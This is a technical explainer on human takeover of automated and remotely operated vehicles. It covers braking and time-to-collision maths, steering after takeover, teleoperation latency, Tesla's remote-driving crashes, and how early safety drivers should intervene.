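Call the gap *s* and the closing speed *c*, so that the time to collision is *s*/*c*. While the driver brakes, the gap shrinks by *c* metres each second, which lowers the time to collision. The closing speed drops by *b* metres per second each second, which raises it. Here *b* is the relative deceleration, or how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. The rule for differentiating a fraction gives the combined effect:

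**rate of change of time to collision = (−c × c + s × b) / c² = −1 + s × b / c²**

Without braking, the second term is zero, and the time to collision falls by one second every second. It rises only when that term exceeds 1, which happens when *b* is greater than *c*²/*s*. Steady braking at half that rate, *c*²/(2*s*), would just avoid a collision. To make the time to collision rise at once, a driver therefore has to brake more than twice as hard as is needed to avoid a collision.

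Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another vehicle and closing at 10 m/s. A relative deceleration of 1.7 m/s² would just avoid a collision, but the time to collision rises immediately only above 3.3 m/s². The driver brakes at a steady 2.5 m/s² more than the vehicle ahead:

| Time since braking began | Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 30 m | 3.0 s |
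| 1 s | 7.5 m/s | 21.3 m | 2.8 s |
| 2 s | 5 m/s | 15 m | 3.0 s |
| 3 s | 2.5 m/s | 11.3 m | 4.5 s |
| 4 s | 0 m/s | 10 m | No longer closing |

The driver brakes hard enough from the start, but the time to collision still falls for a little over a second, and the gap shrinks by a third in that time. If the vehicle ahead were also braking, at 2 m/s², the driver would have to brake at 4.5 m/s² for the same result.

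The effect is much stronger with a stationary obstacle. In the opening example, the car was travelling at 30 m/s and had 60 metres left when the brakes took effect. The time to collision would rise at once only if the car braked at more than 15 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. With hard braking at 8 m/s², the time to collision falls from two seconds to just under one, and it starts to rise only when the car is 7.5 metres from the lorry. The car still stops in time, but a driver who expects the danger to ease quickly after braking might conclude that the brakes are not working and swerve into the next lane.

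### How braking builds up

These sums assume full braking from the first moment, but a real car needs time to build up brake force. Wang and Zhou simulate driving after a takeover with a model in which the car's deceleration lags behind the driver's demand by 0.3 seconds. With this type of lag, the car reaches 63% of the braking the driver wants after 0.3 seconds and 95% after 0.9 seconds. In an emergency stop from 30 m/s, the lag adds about nine metres to the stopping distance, the same as not braking at all for 0.3 seconds. The model also limits how abruptly the deceleration can change, which adds a little more distance. The 0.3 seconds is a setting in the model, so a test organisation would have to measure the figure for its own vehicles.

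Drivers also build up their braking gradually, because they match it to how urgent the situation looks. One visual cue is looming, the rate at which an object seems to grow as it gets closer. Wang and Zhou measure it as closing speed divided by the gap, which is the inverse of time to collision. They fitted their model to 822 takeovers in which the driver kept following the same vehicle. In this model, doubling the looming doubles the braking if speed and gap are the same.

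Looming is a poor guide to how much braking a stationary obstacle requires. To a driver travelling at 30 m/s, a stopped lorry 150 metres away has the same looming as a car 25 metres away that is travelling 5 m/s slower. Avoiding the lorry requires braking of at least 3.0 m/s², but avoiding the car requires only 0.5 m/s². The fitted model gives about 2.6 m/s² for the lorry, which is slightly too little, and 3.9 m/s² for the car, which is far more than needed. The model describes people following moving traffic, so its figure for the lorry is only a rough indication, but it suggests that a driver who brakes by feel may start too gently when the obstacle is stationary and more braking is needed.

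The same model helps explain why the gap is often shrinking fast by the time a driver steps in. Wang and Zhou simulated how a human driver would have handled each second of the approach and compared that with what the automation did. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing in faster than the simulated human would have allowed. Including this comparison improved the prediction of takeovers only slightly, so drivers must also have had other reasons.

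### Braking too hard and steering too much

In the 323 rapid approaches, the median peak deceleration was 3.3 m/s², and 17% of the drivers exceeded 5 m/s². Hard braking can be appropriate, since restoring a safety margin quickly takes more than the minimum braking. Its main risk is to the vehicle behind.

Urgency makes drivers steer less steadily as well as brake harder. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, 40 people in a simulator, initially travelling at 88 km/h, had to steer round a car stopped diagonally across two lanes. They had three or five seconds' warning, in light or dense traffic. Drivers with five seconds in light traffic reversed the direction of the wheel least often. A shorter warning, denser traffic or both raised the rate of these corrections by more than half, but did not significantly change the largest steering angle.

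In more urgent situations, the same drivers responded sooner but took longer to complete the whole process, which ended when they had returned to their lane and switched the automation back on. The experimenters deleted the data from runs that ended in a collision, so the results probably make the urgent takeovers look better than they were.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors*, recorded the eye movements, arm muscle activity and steering of 15 drivers on a test rig that combined real car parts with a simulation. For about the first second after the request to take over, the drivers hardly steered. From about two to six seconds they steered too far and corrected themselves, and after six seconds the steering settled. These times are approximate, and the researchers illustrate them with the curves of only three drivers.

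The recordings suggest two reasons for the overshoot. The drivers' arm muscles first tensed all at once and only later worked in a coordinated pattern. The drivers also chose a lane before they had finished looking around, then revised the decision as they learned more. Experienced drivers took in the scene faster than novices at every speed and warning time in the experiment.

### When the steering feels different

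People learn how far to turn the wheel by feeling how the car responds. At twice the speed, the same turn of the wheel produces roughly four times the sideways acceleration. A driver who switches on the automation in slow traffic and takes over at motorway speed therefore last felt the steering when it was much less sensitive. Watching the road go by faster is not enough for drivers to adjust while the automation steers, as Mole, Markkula and colleagues report in *Drivers Fail to Calibrate to Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving*.

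Russell, Harbott and colleagues, in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested on a track the effect of a change in steering (described by Kubota, 2016, for Stanford News). Twenty-two people drove a 15-second course with a straight and a lane change, and the car then drove itself back to the start. After four runs, the researchers changed the steering ratio from 15:1 to 2:1, so the front wheels turned 7.5 times as far for the same movement of the steering wheel.

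The drivers knew the steering had changed and could try it out on the straight, but they still wobbled through the lane change and steered quite differently from before. After ten runs, the researchers restored the original steering, and the drivers then turned the wheel too little. Nobody missed the lane change in either phase. The steering change was also larger than most drivers would meet in an ordinary takeover, so the problem is probably smaller in practice.

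Ilana Nisky, one of the researchers, attributes the result to the difference between explicit and implicit learning. A driver can know that the steering has changed, but the part of the brain that controls the movement has to learn the change by steering. A verbal warning before a takeover is therefore unlikely to remove the effect.

### How long drivers take to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) gives the longest of the well-known estimates. Its analysis covered 37 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds, on a motorway with gentle bends and a 70 mph limit. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. The drivers then steered manually for a minute.

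In both drives, people made few steering corrections for the first ten seconds, then many, and their steering settled after 35 to 40 seconds. They kept their eyes more steadily on the road after the predictable switches than after those triggered by their looking away. Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as a lag before drivers really resumed control. But the minute contained no emergency, so drivers may also have had little need to steer. For the same reason, the 40 seconds measure the return to smooth driving, not the time a driver needs to get past an obstacle.

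Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, reached a similar figure with 20 drivers in a large moving simulator at the University of Iowa. After most requests the drivers took control in 4.1 seconds on average, but their steering remained more variable for up to 30 seconds. They often took more than 20 seconds to give the road their normal share of attention. The researchers conclude that a driver may be vulnerable for 15 to 25 seconds after taking control.

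That conclusion depends partly on the measures. The attention measure averages the driver's gaze over 17 seconds, so it would rise slowly even if the driver looked up at once and kept looking. The steering measure shows more variation between drivers and events in the first half-minute than in the second. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of each driver with their own normal steering.

Later work found shorter times. Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 704 takeovers from two simulator experiments on city roads. Steering settled about eight seconds after the driver took control, and speed settled after eight to ten. But the last period they examined began 12 seconds after the takeover, so their method could not have detected a driver who settled after 35 seconds.

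The same paper reviews experiments that measured very different stabilisation times. When Kim and colleagues asked drivers to say "stable" once they felt in full control, the average times in three experiments ranged from 11.5 to 28.7 seconds. In another team's study, about a quarter of drivers still had trouble staying in their lane more than five minutes after the takeover. There is probably no single stabilisation time, because steering, speed, attention and confidence recover at different rates.

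In real cars the after-effects have been small. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022), in *Automation Aftereffects*, had 17 Volvo employees follow another car round a test track at up to 70 km/h while a hidden driver simulated the automation. The request to take over came about five to seven seconds before the car ahead moved aside and revealed a narrow path between traffic cones. Nobody crashed, and the drivers began steering at least as early as in manual driving. They drove slightly faster, reaching 18.9 m/s on average instead of 18.0, and their peak sideways acceleration was a little higher.

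The encouraging result may be due as much to the early request to take over as to the use of a real car. Most drivers had their hands on the wheel before the cones came into view, and they had practised the manoeuvre. Even so, after 14 minutes of automation, four of the 17 failed to switch it off at the first attempt because they clicked the two buttons on the wheel instead of holding them down for 0.6 seconds. In an emergency, a driver who makes this mistake may wrongly believe they have control.

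Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an experiment on public roads in which every driver stabilised their driving within five seconds. *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues, 2023) reports almost no after-effects in 20 people who drove in rush-hour traffic around San Francisco. These takeovers were not urgent, so they are weak evidence of how someone drives just after swerving round a lorry at 110 km/h.

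Such a driver may also be shaken for longer than the car's movements suggest. In the experiments that Gruden and colleagues analysed, heart rate began to fall only about eight seconds after the takeover, and the skin's electrical response, a sign of stress, had not settled by the end of the measurements. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that a driver in this state would respond worse to a second emergency. One could easily arise on a motorway, where the traffic behind may have to brake or swerve for the same obstacle.

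## The added delay for remote operators

A remote driver has to notice, understand, decide and move just as a driver in the car does, but with an added delay in both the video from the car and the commands sent back to it. On recent test systems, the video is about 0.15 to 0.2 seconds old when it appears on the screen.

### From the camera to the wheels

A camera on the car captures a frame, and a computer compresses it (encoding) to make it small enough to send over a mobile network. The network carries it to the operator's workplace, where another computer unpacks it and shows it on a screen. The operator responds with a command, which travels back over the network to the car's computer. That computer passes the command to the steering or brakes, which take time to move.

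Engineers call the delay from the camera lens to the screen "glass-to-glass latency". *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) measures it with a light that comes on in front of the camera every two seconds and a sensor on the screen that detects when the light appears there. Most readings were between 150 and 160 milliseconds. The researchers add 18 to 20 milliseconds for a 5G connection, or 2 to 3 for short-range radio.

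Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, measured an average delay of 202 milliseconds with a Kia Soul on a 5G network. A message took 47 milliseconds to cross the network and come back. If each direction took half of that, nearly 180 of the 202 milliseconds came from the camera, the computers and the screen, so a faster network would shorten the delay only slightly.

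*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) also covers the delay between the operator's steering and the car's response. The researchers put motion sensors on both steering wheels and timed how long the car's wheel took to follow the operator's. Switching from 4G to 5G generally saved only 10 to 20 milliseconds, because the two networks shared the same core. The steering delay was clearly shorter than in an earlier test, where the median was close to 800 milliseconds. A command can therefore take much longer to have an effect than the picture takes to arrive. The car was parked because the sensors were wired together, so the measurements leave out the effect of driving through an area with a poor signal.

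If the picture takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the command takes another 0.1 seconds to reach the car and take effect, the link delay is 0.3 seconds. In that time, the car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph (4.5 m/s) and 4 metres at 30 mph (13.4 m/s). If the operator also needs one second to respond, the distances rise to 5.8 and 17.4 metres, plus the braking distance. With a steering delay of 0.8 seconds instead of 0.1, the car would travel 13.4 metres at 30 mph during the link delay alone.

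### Steering with a late picture

Video delay probably harms steering more than it harms an emergency stop. A stop needs one command, while steering needs a series of small corrections, each based on the result of the last. A remote driver who turns the wheel and sees nothing happen may turn it further. By the time the video shows the turn, the car has turned too far, and the driver may overcorrect in the other direction. *Predicted Trajectory Guidance Control Framework of Teleoperated Ground Vehicles Compensating for Delays* (2022) describes this pattern of oversteering and repeated correction.

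In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steered a small mobile robot with several levels of delay. They first became significantly slower and less accurate between 200 and 300 milliseconds. The statistics imply that only ten people took part, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect at shorter delays. A car also moves faster than the robot, so it covers more ground during the same delay. The result is therefore a reason for caution above 200 milliseconds, but it does not show that shorter delays are safe on a road.

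Both experiments compared fixed delays, but the delay on a mobile network varies. A steady delay is probably easier to cope with, because an operator can learn to start each turn a little early. If the delay jumps between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds, starting early by the same amount works only some of the time. Engineers can make the video delay steady by holding every frame until a fixed time after its capture, but then every frame is as late as the slow ones. Experiments that compare a steady delay with a variable one of the same average would show whether the steadiness is worth the extra delay.

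Unlike a person in the car, a remote driver also can't feel it brake, lean or touch a kerb, and has to work this out from the picture. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists the lack of physical feel, delay and limited situation awareness as reasons for caution about remote driving. This is a journalist's judgement, but it fits the Stanford experiment described earlier, in which drivers had to relearn the steering by using it. Remote drivers who join only when a car signals for help also haven't seen the traffic and roadworks signs that a safety driver would have seen in the preceding minutes.

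### Advising, stopping and driving

Remote staff can advise the automation, order the vehicle to stop, or drive it. In early 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these their staff do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice. The lorry follows a suggestion only if it can do so safely, and if nobody answers, it carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo and Zoox described similar arrangements, and only Tesla reported that its staff sometimes drive.

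Remote advice is too slow for an emergency. According to Waymo's letter, an average request takes "a matter of seconds" to answer, and the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before the agent replies. A car at 30 mph would travel 67 metres during a five-second wait. Little of the delay comes from the network connection. Waymo's *Advice, not control* gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 to those abroad.

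Senator Edward J. Markey's staff are more worried about these delays. Their report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, lists average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, depending on the company, and worst cases of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that no federal standard limits the delay for remote assistance. But a limit suited to remote driving is hard to apply to remote assistance, because the automation keeps driving while it waits for advice.

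Wrong advice is a more convincing concern. Markey's office describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies argue that their cars reject unsafe suggestions. A car can check whether a suggested path is clear, but if it needs a person to interpret a situation, it may be unable to detect a wrong answer.

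Ordering a stop is better suited to an emergency, because the operator sends a single command and the automation still steers. Motional lets its agents direct a vehicle to stop in limited circumstances, such as at an emergency scene. Their messages take about 80 milliseconds to reach the car, while messages from the car take 300. A stop order could help if a car is heading slowly towards a flooded street. It would not have helped the Las Vegas shuttle, which had already stopped when the lorry backed into it.

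Someone also has to be watching when the danger appears. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars per agent. The agents don't monitor the cars, and they respond only when a car sends a request. An agent in this position cannot catch a silent failure, because the car does not detect the problem and so sends no request.

Remote driving could in principle replace a missing driver, but it depends most on the communications link. Tesla describes it in its letter as a last resort for moving a car stuck somewhere awkward. Operators can take control only at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the hard shoulder of a fast road, at 2 mph and with fixed steering angles, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey. Both tools are for recovering a vehicle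 that has stopped or nearly stopped, not for avoiding a crash.

Waymo says it does not use remote driving because it is sensitive to delay. Delay is an obstacle in a split-second emergency. In the Leeds experiment on silent steering failures, drivers facing the most severe failure took over with 1.1 seconds left on average, and a link delay of 0.3 seconds would use up more than a quarter of that. But those drivers were already watching the road with their hands on the wheel. A remote operator could match them only by watching one car continuously, and the company would then be paying for a driver with a worse view who loses control whenever the connection fails. Aurora also has a security reason to rule out remote driving, since an intruder cannot steer a lorry remotely if the system doesn't allow Aurora's own staff to do it.

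### Tesla's remote-driving crashes

Tesla has reported two crashes in Austin, Texas, in which a remote operator was driving and a safety monitor was in the car. No passengers were aboard either time, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

According to Electrek's account of Tesla's report to NHTSA, a Tesla's automated driving system failed to move the car forward in July 2025, and the safety monitor asked for support. The remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph.

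Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the federal narrative of the January 2026 crash. The safety monitor asked for help with navigation, and the remote operator took over while the car was stopped. In clear weather, the operator drove straight on and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre. The form lists the driver type as "None" and the automation as engaged, so only the narrative shows that a person was driving.

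These accounts do not show that delay caused either crash. The January narrative does not mention delay, and companies write such reports themselves, without any finding of fault by NHTSA. At 9 mph, a car travels 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, which could determine whether it passes a barricade or scrapes it. But an operator could also have misjudged the car's width on the screen or failed to see the barricade. To distinguish between these explanations, investigators would need to know what the screen showed at each moment, what the operator did and when the car responded. Tesla told Markey that it logs all remote actions, so it may have much of this information.

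The January narrative also doesn't record whether the safety monitor tried to stop the car. Someone on board sees the road without delay and can feel a kerb, so they are well placed to notice a remote driver's mistake. But after asking for help, they may assume the remote driver has seen the obstacle, much as a Level 2 driver assumes the automation has.

Three more crashes followed in 2026, all without reported injuries. In Houston in May, a remote operator getting a car out of a dead-end road drove onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. In August, remote operators hit a parked car in Dallas at about 0.4 mph and a rubbish container in Austin at about 1 mph, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. At 1 mph, a car moves only about 13 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. Both August crashes happened in narrow gaps, and poor judgement of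 the remaining space seems at least as likely to explain them as delay.

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for remote driving, because the company does not disclose how often its operators drive remotely. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports would not include interventions that went well. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, found no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Those companies do not drive their cars remotely, so this result is expected and is little evidence of how risky remote driving is.

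### Training for delay and lost connections

The companies' letters describe fairly thorough training. Tesla's operators take classroom lessons and practise driving, then work through simulations of real cases before a team lead approves them. Motional's programme takes about 60 days and includes practice on a closed course. May Mobility's trainees start in a simulator, then assist real vehicles under supervision, first away from public roads and then on them. Waymo trains its agents on replays of real events, certifies them separately for each type of request and repeats the certification every six months.

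Much less of the training concerns the connection between the operator and the car. Waymo instructs its agents to escalate the problem if the delay becomes significant, and its cars look for a safe place to pull over if they cannot keep a stable connection. Motional's and Nuro's cars also bring themselves to a safe state when the connection fails. Tesla's system checks the connection before accepting commands, but its letter does not explain what the car does if the connection drops while someone is driving it remotely. None of the seven letters describes practice with delayed video or a deliberately broken connection.

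The companies offer no evidence that their training helps operators cope with delay. Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct and how long they take. The testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme in 2025, but against an industry guide to remote assistance, not remote driving. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) does cover remote driving. It analyses 183 cases in Las Vegas in which a safety driver in the car had to step in because of the remote driver's performance. It recommends targeted training, but the cases don't show that training would prevent the remote drivers' mistakes.

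Until someone tests such training, the best guide to designing it is how the delay works. Remote drivers could practise on a closed course at walking pace, first with the delay they will normally have and then with the longest one the system allows. They would learn to make a small steering movement and wait to see its effect before making another. An instructor could also freeze the picture without warning. A frozen view of an empty road looks just like a live one, so the screen needs to show clearly that the picture has stopped. The trainee needs to learn to brake at once when this happens, instead of waiting for the picture to return. If the command link has failed too, the brake command will not arrive, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

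## Working out when an operator must intervene

An operator who knows the total delay can easily work out how far from a hazard they have to start responding. It is harder to choose which delay to plan for and to decide how sure the operator must be that something is wrong.

### The distance needed to stop

A vehicle travels at full speed during the delay and then slows to a stop. If *v* is the speed, *L* the total delay and *a* the deceleration:

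**distance needed = v × L + v² / (2a)**

The table assumes braking at 7 m/s², slightly less than the 8 m/s² in the opening example, because the road and tyres may not be perfect.

| Total delay | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 31 m | 49 m | 94 m |
| 2.5 s | 54 m | 79 m | 139 m |
| 4 s | 76 m | 109 m | 184 m |

Suppose an operator travelling at 30 m/s allows for a one-second delay and so starts to respond 94 metres from a stopped lorry. If the delay is actually 2.5 seconds, the car covers 75 metres before the brakes take effect. It has 19 metres left and hits the lorry at about 25 m/s (90 km/h).

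Small errors matter too. Unless the extra delay uses up the whole braking distance, the impact speed is √(2 × *a* × *v* × extra delay). At 30 m/s, braking a tenth of a second late leads to a collision at 23 km/h, and braking half a second late leads to one at 52 km/h. A braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres, so it is still moving fast if it hits something just before it would have stopped.

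The formula assumes that the obstacle is stationary, the car keeps its speed during the delay, and it then brakes fully in a straight line on a level road. If the vehicle ahead is moving steadily, *v* is the closing speed. *L* should include the time brake force takes to build up. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the distance needed rises from 139 metres to 188. The formula also ignores steering. At motorway speed, steering round an obstacle can take less room than stopping, but only if the next lane is free and the operator has checked it.

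If *L* is the total delay, the formula gives the distance at which the first sign of danger must appear. An operator who has been watching the lorry for some time needs to count only the remaining delay.

*The Safety Shell* (2023), a design for handling the limits of automated driving, applies a similar idea to the automation itself. It defines a "last safe intervention time", which is how long the vehicle can stay on its planned path before it must start an emergency response. The system tests later and later starting times for an escape manoeuvre and keeps the latest one at which the predicted risk stays acceptable. A human operator has to act earlier than this by the length of their remaining delay.

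A sensible operator acts before the last safe moment. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021) considers a supervisor who takes over when an automated vehicle joining a motorway might collide with another car. It proposes that the supervisor need not act while a possible collision is far off, but should take control early enough to avoid it comfortably. For the stopped lorry, braking comfortably at 3 m/s² after a 2.5-second delay requires 225 metres. An operator who starts to respond between 225 and 139 metres away can still stop, but must brake harder the later they respond.

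Some evidence suggests that starting an avoidance manoeuvre early matters more than reacting fast. Louw and colleagues (2017) found that a long takeover time did not predict whether drivers crashed, but starting the manoeuvre late relative to the closing gap did. The drivers who crashed had started it at a time to collision of less than about 3.3 seconds.

### Waiting to see whether the vehicle will brake

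Operators often see a hazard early enough to act but wait to find out whether the automation will deal with it, which it usually does. They have to judge how long they can wait before it is too late to avoid the hazard themselves.

Suppose the automation normally brakes at a comfortable rate, *a*<sub>c</sub>, and the operator can brake at an emergency rate, *a*<sub>e</sub>. The automation should start braking at a distance of *v*²/(2*a*<sub>c</sub>). If it does not, emergency braking must take effect by *v*²/(2*a*<sub>e</sub>). Dividing the distance between these points by the speed gives the time left:

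**time left = (v / 2) × (1/a<sub>c</sub> − 1/a<sub>e</sub>)**

With 3 m/s² for the automation and 7 m/s² for the operator:

| Speed | Automation should start braking | Emergency braking must take effect | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 38 m away | 16 m away | 1.4 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 67 m away | 29 m away | 1.9 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 150 m away | 64 m away | 2.9 s |

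The operator's delay, including the moment it takes to realise that the car is not slowing down, has to fit into this time. At 30 m/s, an operator with a delay of 2.5 seconds brakes just in time. At 15 m/s, the same operator is more than a second too late, and the car reaches the obstacle at full speed just as the brakes take effect.

Operators have less time to intervene at lower speeds because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. At half the speed, the stretch of road between the two points is a quarter as long, and the car crosses it in half the time. An operator with a delay of one second can safely wait until the automation's normal braking point only above about 38 km/h, and one with a delay of 2.5 seconds only above about 95 km/h. This is a problem for safety drivers in towns, where the low speed makes waiting feel safe.

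The time the operator has to intervene depends heavily on how the automation normally brakes. If it brakes at 2 m/s², the time left at 15 m/s rises from 1.4 to 2.7 seconds. If it brakes later, at 5 m/s², the time falls to 0.4 seconds. On a wet road where the operator can brake at no more than 4 m/s², automation still set to brake at 3 m/s² leaves 0.6 seconds. A company could therefore make a test vehicle easier to supervise by having it brake earlier and more gently.

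These figures depend on the normal braking point being fixed and known. In practice it varies, so the operator cannot be sure that the automation is braking late until some of the time available to intervene has passed. Automation complacency also makes it harder to intervene in time. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a car that stops correctly at 999 stop signs in a row and then drives through the next one, and doubts that any human supervisor would still be ready to brake.

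Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in the University of York guidance mentioned earlier, add that safety drivers who rarely need to intervene may mistake signs of danger for false alarms. Drivers also report the failures that are easiest to spot, and engineers correct them. The remaining failures tend to be harder to notice, so the driver may not see anything wrong until it is too late to intervene.

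An operator can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand where to act. Approaching a red light at 54 km/h, a safety driver could hold a foot over the brake and decide to press it if the car has not begun to slow by the point where it usually does. If movement, release and brake build-up then take 0.8 seconds, the driver has 0.6 seconds to notice that the car is not slowing. That is very little time, so in town it is safer to choose a point before the car's usual one, even though the automation would often have braked a moment later.

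### Planning for a slow response

As with takeover times, the average delay is a poor basis for planning. The following illustration assumes that the total delay has a log-normal distribution, with a median of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of the logarithm of 0.5. Both figures are invented. The distances assume a speed of 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s².

| Plan based on | Delay | Distance needed | Responses that are too slow |
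| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1.5 s | 109 m | 50% |
| Mean | 1.7 s | 115 m | 40% |
| 90th percentile | 2.8 s | 150 m | 10% |
| 95th percentile | 3.4 s | 167 m | 5% |
| 99th percentile | 4.8 s | 208 m | 1% |

A plan based on the mean response time would fail in two emergencies out of five. An operator who followed it but took the 95th-percentile time to respond would hit the obstacle at about 97 km/h. At the 99th percentile, the operator would hit it before the brakes took effect.

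Even planning for the 95th percentile delay, 3.4 seconds, may not be enough for an organisation with many vehicles. If its operators face 20 independent emergencies that each leave exactly that long for the delay, there is a 64% chance that at least one response will be too slow. Planning for the 99th percentile reduces this to 18%, but operators then have to act so early that many more interventions will be unnecessary.

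Reducing speed is often a better remedy than practice, no amount of which is likely to save as much distance. At 15 m/s, stopping after a 4.8-second delay takes 88 metres, less than a typical response takes at 30 m/s.

The organisation should time the whole delay where it can. If it measures each part separately and adds up the 95th percentiles, it will usually overestimate the delay, because the operator is unlikely to be slow to notice in the same emergency that the system is slow to release control. It also needs separate figures for different kinds of emergency. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) argues that no fixed response time fits every situation, because people respond to a violation of their expectations, which can be sudden or gradual. Safety drivers' response times for sudden braking would therefore be a bad basis for planning for a slow drift.

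### How sure the operator needs to be

At the last safe moment, the operator usually does not know whether the automation will work. They can mistakenly take over when it would have worked, with a loss of *F*, or mistakenly leave it on when it is about to fail, with a loss of *H*.

Let *p* be the chance that the automation will fail. The expected cost of intervening is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the intervention is needless whenever the automation would have coped. The expected cost of leaving it alone is *p* × *H*. Intervening is better when *p* × *H* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which gives:

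**intervene when p > F / (F + H)**

A missed failure can kill someone, while a needless takeover usually causes a jolt and a delay of a few seconds, so the operator should intervene even when failure is unlikely. The threshold would be a 50% chance of failure if the two mistakes were equally bad, but it is 1% if a missed failure is 99 times as bad. In that case, an operator who is 98% sure that the car will stop should still take over, because a 2% chance of failure is above the threshold.

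The operator does not need to take over at every junction. Suppose the automation fails to stop on one approach in 1,000. Before anything unusual happens, the chance of failure is 0.1%, well below the threshold. Now suppose the car has not braked by the point where it normally does. This happens on every failed approach, but also on 2% of the good ones, when the car brakes a little late. The chance of failure is now about 4.8%, which is above the threshold, so the operator should brake every time this happens, even though about 20 out of every 21 such interventions will prove needless.

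The derivation assumes that an intervention always prevents the harm. If it succeeds only with probability *q*, the threshold becomes *F*/(*F* + *qH*). With a 50% chance of success, the 1% threshold rises to about 2%. This is still low, so an operator who is late should usually still intervene, though the expected benefit is halved.

The harm from a needless intervention also depends on what the operator does. In the next table, the harm from a missed failure is set at 100 and the values for *F* are invented.

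| Intervention | *F* | Intervene when the chance of failure exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gentle braking with nobody close behind | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| Hard braking with a car close behind | 10 | 9% |
| Swerving into a lane that the operator has not checked | 50 | 33% |

Drivers cannot work out such percentages at the wheel, but an instructor can use them to teach two habits: braking gently on slight suspicion, and swerving only when there is strong reason to think the car will fail and the next lane is clear. Gentle braking also gives the driver more time to assess the situation.

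The employer can distort the decision by penalizing the driver for needless interventions. Companies have long used the number of disengagements as a measure of progress. In *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality*, Koopman warns that this could encourage safety drivers to take chances in uncertain situations to make the numbers look better. A driver who expects a reprimand might treat *F* as 20 instead of 1, which, with *H* at 99, raises the threshold from 1% to 17%. California no longer requires the annual disengagement reports, but a company can create the same pressure with internal targets.

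### What needless interventions cost

A needless takeover can injure someone. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was driving itself at about 21 mph along a main road in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane to get round a lorry. According to Waymo's collision report (2018), the test driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and began to change lanes to the right. A motorcyclist doing about 28 mph had just entered that lane to overtake. The car and the motorcycle collided, injuring the motorcyclist.

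The driver had not seen the motorcycle, but the automation had been tracking it. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) reports a simulation in which the system avoided both vehicles by slowing down and moving slightly within its lane. Waymo was judging its own product, but the manoeuvre is plausible. The case is stronger evidence against swerving than against intervening, because the motorcycle would probably have passed on the right if the driver had braked in lane.

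Hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. Suppose the operator brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 m/s, and the driver one second behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then brakes equally hard. The cars still collide, with a speed difference of about 38 km/h. If the operator brakes at only 3 m/s², the following driver can stay about 24 metres back. Intervening early therefore reduces the risk of a rear-end collision, as long as the operator uses the extra time to brake gently.

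Real data give little sign that cautious operators cause many such crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) lists every contact during 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all of them with a trained operator at the wheel. Of 18 actual contacts, 14 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle struck the Waymo car. In most of these, the Waymo car was waiting or slowing for traffic or signals, and the paper attributes none to needless braking by an operator. But these roads had speed limits of 45 mph or less, so the data do not cover hard braking on a motorway.

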